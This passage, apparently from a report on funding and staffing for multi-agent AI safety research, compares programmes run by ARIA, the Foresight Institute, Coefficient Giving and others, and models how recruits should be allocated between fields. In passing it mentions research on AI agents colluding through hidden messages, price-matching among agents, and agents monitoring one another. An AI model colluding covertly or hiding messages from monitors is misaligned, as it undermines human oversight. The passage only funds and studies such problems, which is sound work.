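ARIA has a much larger programme of its own, Scaling Trust, which funds infrastructure and basic research that would let AI agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. ARIA's *Funded projects* puts the programme's budget at nearly £50 million. One group is automating the design of the rules by which agents interact, and another is testing how well agents can find flaws in cryptographic protocols. A Cambridge team is embedding watermarks in robots' movements, and a theory project aims to train models that produce a checkable proof alongside each answer. ARIA also runs a competition in which these tools have to work while others attack them.

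Not all of the £50 million should be counted as spending on multi-agent safety. One project supplies data from automated manufacturing, and much of the rest would make agents more useful as well as safer, which could speed up their deployment. ARIA makes the results open-source by default, so outsiders can at least inspect them.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, used to have a programme for multi-agent security. In its 2025 calls, it made safe multi-agent scenarios one of four AI safety categories that shared about $5 million a year. An even split would have given the category about $1.25 million. But the institute warned applicants in its *Request for Proposals* that the programme's focus was shifting and that only a few exceptional projects would receive money in the third quarter.

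The institute then reorganised its grants around two hubs, in San Francisco and Berlin. Foresight Institute's *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* lists "decentralized and cooperative AI" as one of seven areas, alongside others such as longevity and nanotechnology. The latest call, which closed on 31 October 2026, still covers multi-agent work, but under narrower conditions. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* gives priority to projects that use AI as their main tool and to people who will work at a hub in person. Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000. A game theorist who works remotely and wants only a salary is therefore unlikely to be funded.

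Of all these funders, the Foresight Institute has the clearest view on polarity. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* seeks ways to align very capable AI without a single central authority, for example by having agents monitor one another. The institute wants to help a multipolar world become more capable while staying safe, and worries about giving all the power to one model, laboratory or government. This is a preference for a multipolar outcome, whereas a funder that was hedging would also set aside some funding in case power becomes concentrated anyway.

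### The large general funders

Coefficient Giving spent about $50 million on AI safety in 2024, 68% of it on evaluations and benchmarks, according to the *Coefficient Giving* page on the reference site Longterm Wiki. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical safety research offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas, one of which mentioned communication among AI systems. An even split would have given that area $1.9 million, or about 5%, and only part of that would have gone to multi-agent work. Some applicants may have proposed multi-agent projects in other areas.

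In the earlier example, 5% would be much too low. At Redwood Research's cost of about $355,000 per person per year, $40 million would pay for about 113 people for one year. If they joined a field of 600 people, ten of whom worked on multi-agent safety, the best plan would put 66 of the 113 (58%) there. If 50 of the 600 already worked on multi-agent safety, the best plan would put 26 (23%) there. Both figures depend on the same guessed weights, and a funder might not find 66 suitable people to hire.

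The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. In the first round, it chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of them, including Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris's work on rules and incentives for AI systems. Part of their project concerns what an AI should remember and what it should deliberately forget. Those choices could shape its behaviour in ways that have no human equivalent.

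That project overlaps with multi-agent safety, although some of it is about how a single system adapts to its users. If it were the only overlapping project among the 60, the share would be 1.7%. The announcement doesn't sort the other projects by topic, so the share could be several times higher. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports multi-agent work, but the share is hard to estimate even roughly without published amounts.

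### A foundation, a themed call or a slice of a general fund

The programmes differ in their reasons as well as their size:

| Programme | Money available | Main reason for funding this work | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint call | Up to $10 million | Agents with different principals are starting to interact, and companies will leave gaps | No single-agent safety, and no solutions that need one principal |
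| Cooperative AI Foundation | $15 million founding commitment | Cooperation among AIs and people matters and others may neglect it | Little interest in commercially valuable results |
| ARIA's Scaling Trust | Nearly £50 million | Agents need secure ways to coordinate for people | Mostly infrastructure |
| Foresight Institute | Typical grants of $30,000–$100,000 | Centralised AI is dangerous | Priority for AI-driven projects at its hubs |
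| AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | £27 million | Powerful AI must do what people intend | No separate allocation announced for multi-agent work |
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 call | Roughly $40 million | Technical AI safety in general | One of 21 areas touches on communication among AIs |

These sums shouldn't be added together, because some funders give money to others. For example, Macroscopic Ventures funds the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Foresight Institute has also supported a Cooperative AI Foundation project on whether agents can collude through hidden messages. ARIA and Schmidt Sciences back both the joint call and the Alignment Project.

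A specialist foundation can support people long enough to build a research group. One such foundation funded Conitzer's laboratory from 2021, well before agents were in wide use, and now knows most of the people in the field. But a specialist also has a reason to keep believing that its field is important. A general funder can compare a multi-agent project with one on interpretability and move money to the better one, but only if its reviewers can judge both. If its call for proposals has no heading for multi-agent work, many researchers won't apply, and the funder may mistake the lack of applications for a lack of good ideas.

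A themed call can bring in many people at once. At $355,000 per person per year, $10 million would support about 14 people for two years, while published estimates put the whole field at between 11 and 50 people. Adding many people at once matters if a field must reach a minimum size before it achieves much. A joint call also lets funders see what the others are funding, so they are less likely to all fill the same gap.

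The drawback of a themed call is that the money runs out after a year or two, and many applicants will be university researchers whose students need support for longer. Schmidt Sciences pays for multi-year projects one year at a time and doesn't guarantee later payments, though it can make exceptions for universities that need the money in advance. If nobody renews the grants, some researchers will probably return to their previous topics. A themed call would therefore work better if a specialist foundation supported the best groups afterwards. The Cooperative AI Foundation would need more money to do that, since the call alone is two-thirds the size of the foundation's initial commitment.

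### Could a developer's money tilt the research?

Google DeepMind helps pay for research that could affect its own products, so its funding choices could be commercially biased. The three papers that inspired the call came from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, so the funders largely set the agenda. Two of the foundation's five trustees, Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, work at Google DeepMind. A third, Jesse Clifton of Macroscopic Ventures, co-wrote the 2022 case for research on AI conflict. Macroscopic Ventures invested in two of Anthropic's early funding rounds and would gain from Anthropic's success if it still holds the shares.

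The call's section on infrastructure gives the objection some support. The funders want researchers to test and strengthen existing systems instead of building replacements, and they cite A2A, the Agent-to-Agent protocol that Google created, as an example. Free security research on A2A would be useful to Google. But the funders reasonably argue that a widely used standard is hard to displace. They also openly criticise such protocols for putting usefulness ahead of security, which a company that only wanted publicity would be unlikely to do.

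Several rules limit the commercial benefit. For-profit companies can be partners in a project but can't lead one. The funders exclude product development, and researchers normally keep the rights to what they produce. The scope also includes limits on how fast agents may act, which could make agents less profitable.

Bias is more likely to appear in what the funders leave out. The call excludes work on the concentration of power and research that mainly advocates particular laws. Both exclusions have innocent explanations, since the call is technical and charities face legal limits on lobbying. Even so, a developer would be less comfortable with research on these topics than with work on a better test environment. The funders haven't published how much of the $10 million each is contributing, and whichever funder pays for a project can attach its own conditions. Researchers who want to show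 that Google's agents collude would be in a stronger position if Schmidt Sciences or ARIA paid for the work.

Developers have paid for outside safety research before. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million, established in 2023 with support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or about a fifth. Refusing such money would reduce the risk of bias, but it would also reduce the amount of research, and could do so substantially in a field with so few other donors. It seems better to accept the money and let people outside the companies choose the projects.

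The field's small size creates a more ordinary conflict of interest. Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques all advise the Cooperative AI Foundation and have all led projects it funded. Most people expert enough to judge this research are also likely to apply for money to do it. Reviewers from nearby fields, such as economics or computer security, would help.

### New research or new labels?

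A funder that announces funding for a topic will attract people who were already working on something similar. If half of the joint call's winners would have done the same research anyway, $10 million would buy only $5 million of additional work on multi-agent safety, plus whatever those researchers' previous funders did with the money they saved.

The Foresight Institute's earlier programme applied the label "multi-agent" broadly. One project under that label studied "embedded" agents, meaning agents whose own machinery is part of the world they act in, which is a question about a single agent. Another grant paid to maintain the software for workshops in which decision-makers explore how AI might develop. Counting grants would therefore be a poor way to measure how much research there is on interacting AIs.

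The joint call has better safeguards. Its funders reject simple games with an AI theme added, as well as standard identity or reputation systems that ignore how agents differ from people. These rules would stop an economist from resubmitting an old auction paper, but the funders could still pay for a suitable study of collusion among leading models that the applicant had already planned and had other money for. The funders could ask applicants what they would do without the grant, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's version of neglectedness suggests, although applicants have a reason to exaggerate their need for it. Comparing the winners' new work with what they published before June 2026 would be more reliable.

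Some relabelling would be useful, because a funder can use the label to change what researchers work on. Far more academics study interacting agents than specialise in multi-agent safety, and moving an experienced researcher from robot football to cascading failures may cost less than training a new one.

### A hedge, or a response to agents already in use?

The joint call's funders justify it mainly by pointing to agents that exist now or will exist soon. They also cite Tomašev and colleagues' argument that general ability may first emerge from a network of agents, and ARIA's hope that secure contracts between agents can "preserve pluralism". But they don't estimate how likely a multipolar future is, or explain how much they would spend if it were less likely. In its strategy for 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) recommended a broad portfolio to manage uncertainty about which activities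 would work, rather than about whether the future will be multipolar.

The difference affects how much a funder should spend. A funder doesn't need to discount research on agents already in use for the chance that the future is unipolar. Without that discount, the probability in the earlier example rises from 0.6 to 1, and the best number of people in multi-agent safety rises from 64 to 100 of 600. That increase is justified only if the research also helps with the dangers that gave it a weight of 0.2, such as conflict between very powerful AIs. A study of how shopping agents pass on errors might be useful as soon as it is published but do little to prevent such a conflict.

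The funders' reasoning also affects which topics they leave uncovered. The joint call requires leading models and realistic conditions, so it favours problems that researchers can already reproduce. Work on binding commitments between two governments' future AIs would be harder to fund through the call, because nobody can yet test such commitments realistically. A donor who wants to hedge could start with this work, since companies have little reason to pay for it and most of the new money goes elsewhere.

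## Who can do this research, and how should the work be divided?

Much of the extra multi-agent research could come from people who would not otherwise work on alignment, such as game theorists, economists and security engineers. Alignment researchers matter most for work that involves training models or looking inside them. Applicants greatly outnumber places. A lack of funding seems to limit the specialist programmes, while AI safety as a whole is short of senior people who can supervise.

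### What each group knows

Game theorists and academics who study multi-agent systems have worked on collusion, bargaining and coordination for decades, so they often already know of problems that an alignment researcher would have to discover. Many know less than alignment researchers do about language models, and a lot of their theory describes perfectly rational players. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* describes a talk in which Marc Lanctot of Google DeepMind argued that models of perfectly rational players aren't enough, because agents have mixed motives, adapt and try to predict one another.

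Economists who study mechanism design know how to write rules that self-interested parties will follow, and rival companies' agents will need such rules. But an auction theorist may assume that each bidder is one person with settled preferences, whereas an AI bidder can run as a thousand copies, and its developer can retrain it overnight. Copies also complicate social choice, which requires a definition of who counts as a voter. Social choice researchers are especially good at finding proposals that people who disagree can accept, and a speaker at the summer school described using language models to write new proposals.

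Security engineers expect somebody to cheat, and they know how to check identities and trace an attack. They may be less alert to harm that involves no intruder, such as the price-matching in Anthropic's pricing game.

Alignment researchers can train models and study their internal activity, and some have access to unreleased models. *Aligning AI Teams* and *Worse Together* show that they can also run good experiments on groups of AIs. They are less likely to know the theory of how rivals reach binding agreements.

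Some projects need two kinds of expertise. For example, Aashiq Muhamed, a doctoral student profiled in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, uses interpretability to look for the mechanisms inside a model that drive collusion.

### Different meanings of "alignment"

*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal et al., 2025) calls for the alignment and multi-agent communities to build a common framework. One obstacle is that the two communities use "alignment" differently. Suppose AI agents deliver medical aid after an earthquake for a charity, two governments and a logistics company. A multi-agent researcher may call the agents aligned if their objectives fit together well enough to deliver the aid. An alignment researcher would ask whether the agents respect human values and their own users' preferences. Agents aligned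 in the first sense could still send supplies to one government's own citizens before people in greater need.

Carichon and colleagues recommend treating these as a single research problem, building tests for misalignment that arises from interaction, and making it possible to trace who is responsible. Their evidence comes mostly from human groups, which may be a poor guide to AI. But at least one of their warnings, that diffusion of responsibility would weaken accountability among agents, has held up well. Srinivasan and colleagues later found signs of such diffusion in teams of coding agents.

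The recommendation to build tests is the easiest to accept, and researchers have begun to follow it in recent experiments. Merging the research problems completely seems unnecessary. A lot of interpretability research can proceed without game theory, and researchers can prove results about auctions without a theory of human values. Shared definitions and test environments would probably provide most of the benefit of merging.

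No study seems to have directly measured how little alignment and multi-agent researchers read each other's work. The closest evidence is about AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. Only 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. But about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so the communities are less separate than the 83% suggests. Researchers can also read each other's work without collaborating, so co-authorship is a stricter test than reading. If alignment and multi-agent research have a similar structure, the links between them would depend heavily on a few people who publish in both.

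### The training programmes

The Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship accepted 14 of 240 applications for 2026, or about 6%. Applications were up 35% on the first cohort, which implies about 178 the year before. The highest-ranked fellows also receive up to $40,000 a year in living costs for up to three years.

The next round, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, is less generous. It offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but no tuition or living stipend, so it will mostly help already-funded students work on cooperative AI rather than create new PhD places. This is a cheap way to influence research, since 14 such budgets would cost about $106,000 a year, less than a third of what Redwood Research spends per person. But some of these students would have chosen the same topic anyway.

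A three-month fellowship in Cape Town ended in April 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that ten fellows took part and the programme accepted about one applicant in 100. One fellow built a benchmark that tests whether agents share private information at the right times, and two others built a tool in which agents deliberate on people's behalf.

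The foundation's summer school in Toronto had 45 participants in 2026, down from more than 65 in 2025, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*. Some people are counted in more than one of the three programmes' totals. Two of the 2026 PhD fellows won the summer school's project prize with two other participants, and two of the Cape Town fellows presented a poster there.

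General AI safety programmes are much larger. MATS, which trains researchers in Berkeley and London, planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its summer cohort, according to its *Summer 2026* page. None of its seven tracks is for multi-agent research, and the two added in autumn 2026 cover biosecurity and founding organisations. The tracks do include multi-agent projects, though. MATS's *Richard Ngo* page describes a philosophical project on multi-agent intelligence and how agents change their values. Another stream, listed on the empirical track's page, studies leading models that work together on real-world goals for long periods.

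Other programmes cover the subject. Ogar (2026) lists multi-agent safety among the areas covered by a nine-week fellowship in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes a cooperative AI track at PIBBSS, which applies ideas from biology and social science to AI safety. The foundation also paid $34,147 for two MATS scholars. One measured the power of AI agents, and the other studied how well models judge what they and other models know.

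### Money, mentors or applicants?

A shortage of applicants doesn't seem to be limiting this research. There were 1,000 applications for the ten places in Cape Town. Applying is easy, so many of the applicants may have been unsuitable, but even if only one in 20 was good enough, that left 50 candidates.

The Cape Town programme was short of money. *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal on the charitable funding site Manifund, said the organisers had secured mentors and a venue but could pay for only six fellows, at about $20,500 each. They wanted 12 to 15 and eventually had ten. Five more would have cost about $100,000. These figures are specific enough to be fairly convincing, even though a fundraising appeal naturally presents money as the problem.

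The wider AI safety field is short of experienced people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts on hiring, finds plenty of young technical researchers but too few senior people to mentor them. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, reported in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that hiring managers have money but can't find enough people who meet their standards. He said this is partly because a new hire has to be worth the time spent managing them and must soon manage others.

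*Industrializing a small field* cites an argument by Boyd Kane that fellowships reject over 95% of qualified applicants because they can't add mentors fast enough. This seems to conflict with Kidd's account, but both could be right if many rejected applicants would have met employers' standards after a year or two of good supervision. Grant-making has the same problem. In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Scott Alexander asked why charities don't hire some of the bright young people who want such jobs. He had been told the work needs relatively senior people, perhaps with six years' experience.

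Supervisors may be easier to find for multi-agent safety than for alignment, because universities already employ people who can supervise much of the work. The 2026 PhD fellows' advisers include Ariel Procaccia at Harvard and Maria-Florina Balcan at Carnegie Mellon. These students take little time from mentors at AI safety organisations. Finding them jobs afterwards is a bigger worry, because even the joint call would fund only about as many people as one year's PhD cohort.

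### What a recruit costs alignment

Recruiting someone for multi-agent safety takes a researcher away from other alignment work if the recruit would otherwise have worked on interpretability, for example, but not if the recruit is an economist who would otherwise have gone on studying auctions.

The backgrounds of the 2026 PhD fellows offer a rough guide to how many recruits would otherwise have done alignment work. Three had been through MATS, and two more describe their own alignment research. The others' fields include statistics, cognitive science and human–computer interaction. A reasonable working assumption is therefore five of every 14 recruits.

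The next table uses the earlier weights, a 60% chance of a multipolar future and 634 people outside multi-agent safety. It gives the net gain from one recruit, where 1 is the good done by one more alignment researcher:

| People in multi-agent safety, and how returns behave | Recruit would never have done alignment | Recruit would have done alignment | Average if 5 in 14 would have |
|---|---|---|---|
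| 11, logarithmic | 6.9 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| 50, logarithmic | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 11, square root | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

If the field has 11 people and returns are logarithmic, it hardly matters where recruits come from. If it has 50 people, the loss to alignment from recruiting someone there offsets about two-thirds of the gain. If returns follow a square root instead, recruiting from alignment does slightly more harm than good, but recruiting an economist is still worthwhile.

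These figures ignore the recruit's salary, so the effect of a hedge on alignment research also depends on whether the field is short of money or of good people. If it is short of money, the economist's salary could have paid for an alignment researcher, and hiring the economist leaves alignment with one fewer person. Kidd reports that the field has money but too few good people to spend it on, in which case hiring the economist takes very little away from alignment research.

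Seniority also matters, because senior researchers are much harder to replace than students. An alignment programme that turns away most of its applicants can replace a student who leaves with someone nearly as good. When a senior researcher leaves, alignment also loses the students that person would have trained. So multi-agent programmes can recruit students quite freely, but should look for supervisors in universities before approaching alignment teams.

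### Two researchers with different skills

Even when one person is better at both kinds of work, dividing it can pay. Take an interpretability researcher and an economist whose output, compared with a typical researcher in each field, is as follows:

| | Alignment | Multi-agent safety |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researcher | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Economist | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Suppose a funder wants 0.8 units of multi-agent work from the pair. If the economist does it full time, the interpretability researcher still produces 2.0 units of alignment work. If the interpretability researcher does it, it takes two-thirds of their time, and the pair produces only about 1.1 units of alignment work. The economist has the comparative advantage in multi-agent work because each unit displaces 0.5 units of alignment work when the economist does it, compared with 1.7 for the interpretability researcher.

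Comparative advantage determines who should switch to multi-agent work first, but how many people should switch depends on how much that work is worth. If a unit of it is worth 1.5 units of alignment work, only the economist should switch. If it is worth 6.9, both should, at least until the field has grown and the next unit is worth less.

An economist and an interpretability researcher could also work together. The economist could design a market in which collusion would be profitable, and the interpretability researcher could then look for signs of collusion inside the models.

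### Does interest matter more than the topic?

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, drafted a comment for his summary of Critch's 2021 post. In it, he guessed that intent alignment was the better choice for technical research, all else equal, but that for any one person this mattered less than which topic interested them more. Critch agreed emphatically.

Shah's advice is right for an individual if interest changes their output by more than the topics differ in value. If people do twice as much on a subject that interests them, which is only a guess, then under the earlier weights and logarithmic returns, interest matters more once multi-agent safety has at least 38 people. If it has only 11, the gap in value is about sevenfold, which is probably too large for interest alone to close. Some published estimates of the field's size are above 38 and others are below, so Shah's advice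 is plausible but could be wrong. It is more likely to hold if returns diminish more slowly.

The advice is less useful to a funder, who can choose among people already interested. A programme with 240 applicants for 14 places doesn't need to persuade a reluctant interpretability researcher to study bargaining. Interests can also change after a good course or a conversation with a mentor, so someone who has never tried multi-agent research may not know how much they would like it.

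### When AI systems do much of the research

AI systems now do much of the coding and a growing share of the research, which makes it easier to move between fields. Kidd expected AI tools to reduce the technical skill that newcomers need and good managers to become the scarcest people within a year or two. An economist who can't program can now have an AI build a simulated market. If that doubled the economist's multi-agent output in the example to 1.6, switching would be worthwhile even if a unit of multi-agent work were worth only a quarter as much as a unit of alignment work.

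Higher productivity doesn't by itself change how people should be divided between the fields. If returns are logarithmic, making everyone in a field ten times as productive adds a fixed amount to the value of the field's work, but the next person to join still adds as much as before. This holds even if AI speeds up one field more than the other.

The result is different if AI systems work independently, because they then act as extra researchers. Developers want to fix their own models, so suppose AI systems do the work of 1,000 alignment researchers and no multi-agent safety work. In a field of 11, the next person's advantage from doing multi-agent work then rises from 6.9 times to about 18 times. If AI systems also do the work of 100 multi-agent researchers, that advantage falls to 1.8 times. What developers ask their AIs to study could therefore matter far more than a few extra fellowships.

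AI labour also costs money. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a team's run in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments would cost about $46. A 2027 PhD fellow who spent the whole $7,000 on computing could afford about 150 runs, too few to compare the two kinds of research precisely. MATS offers fellows on its technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing in its winter 2027 programme.

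Human judgement will probably remain scarce for longest in theoretical work on bargaining, where experiments can't settle whether an argument is right. One MATS stream is trying to make models better at such conceptual questions. Until models improve, experienced game theorists will be hard to replace, and it may be quicker to interest them in AI than to train new ones, since a student who starts a five-year PhD in 2027 won't finish until 2032.
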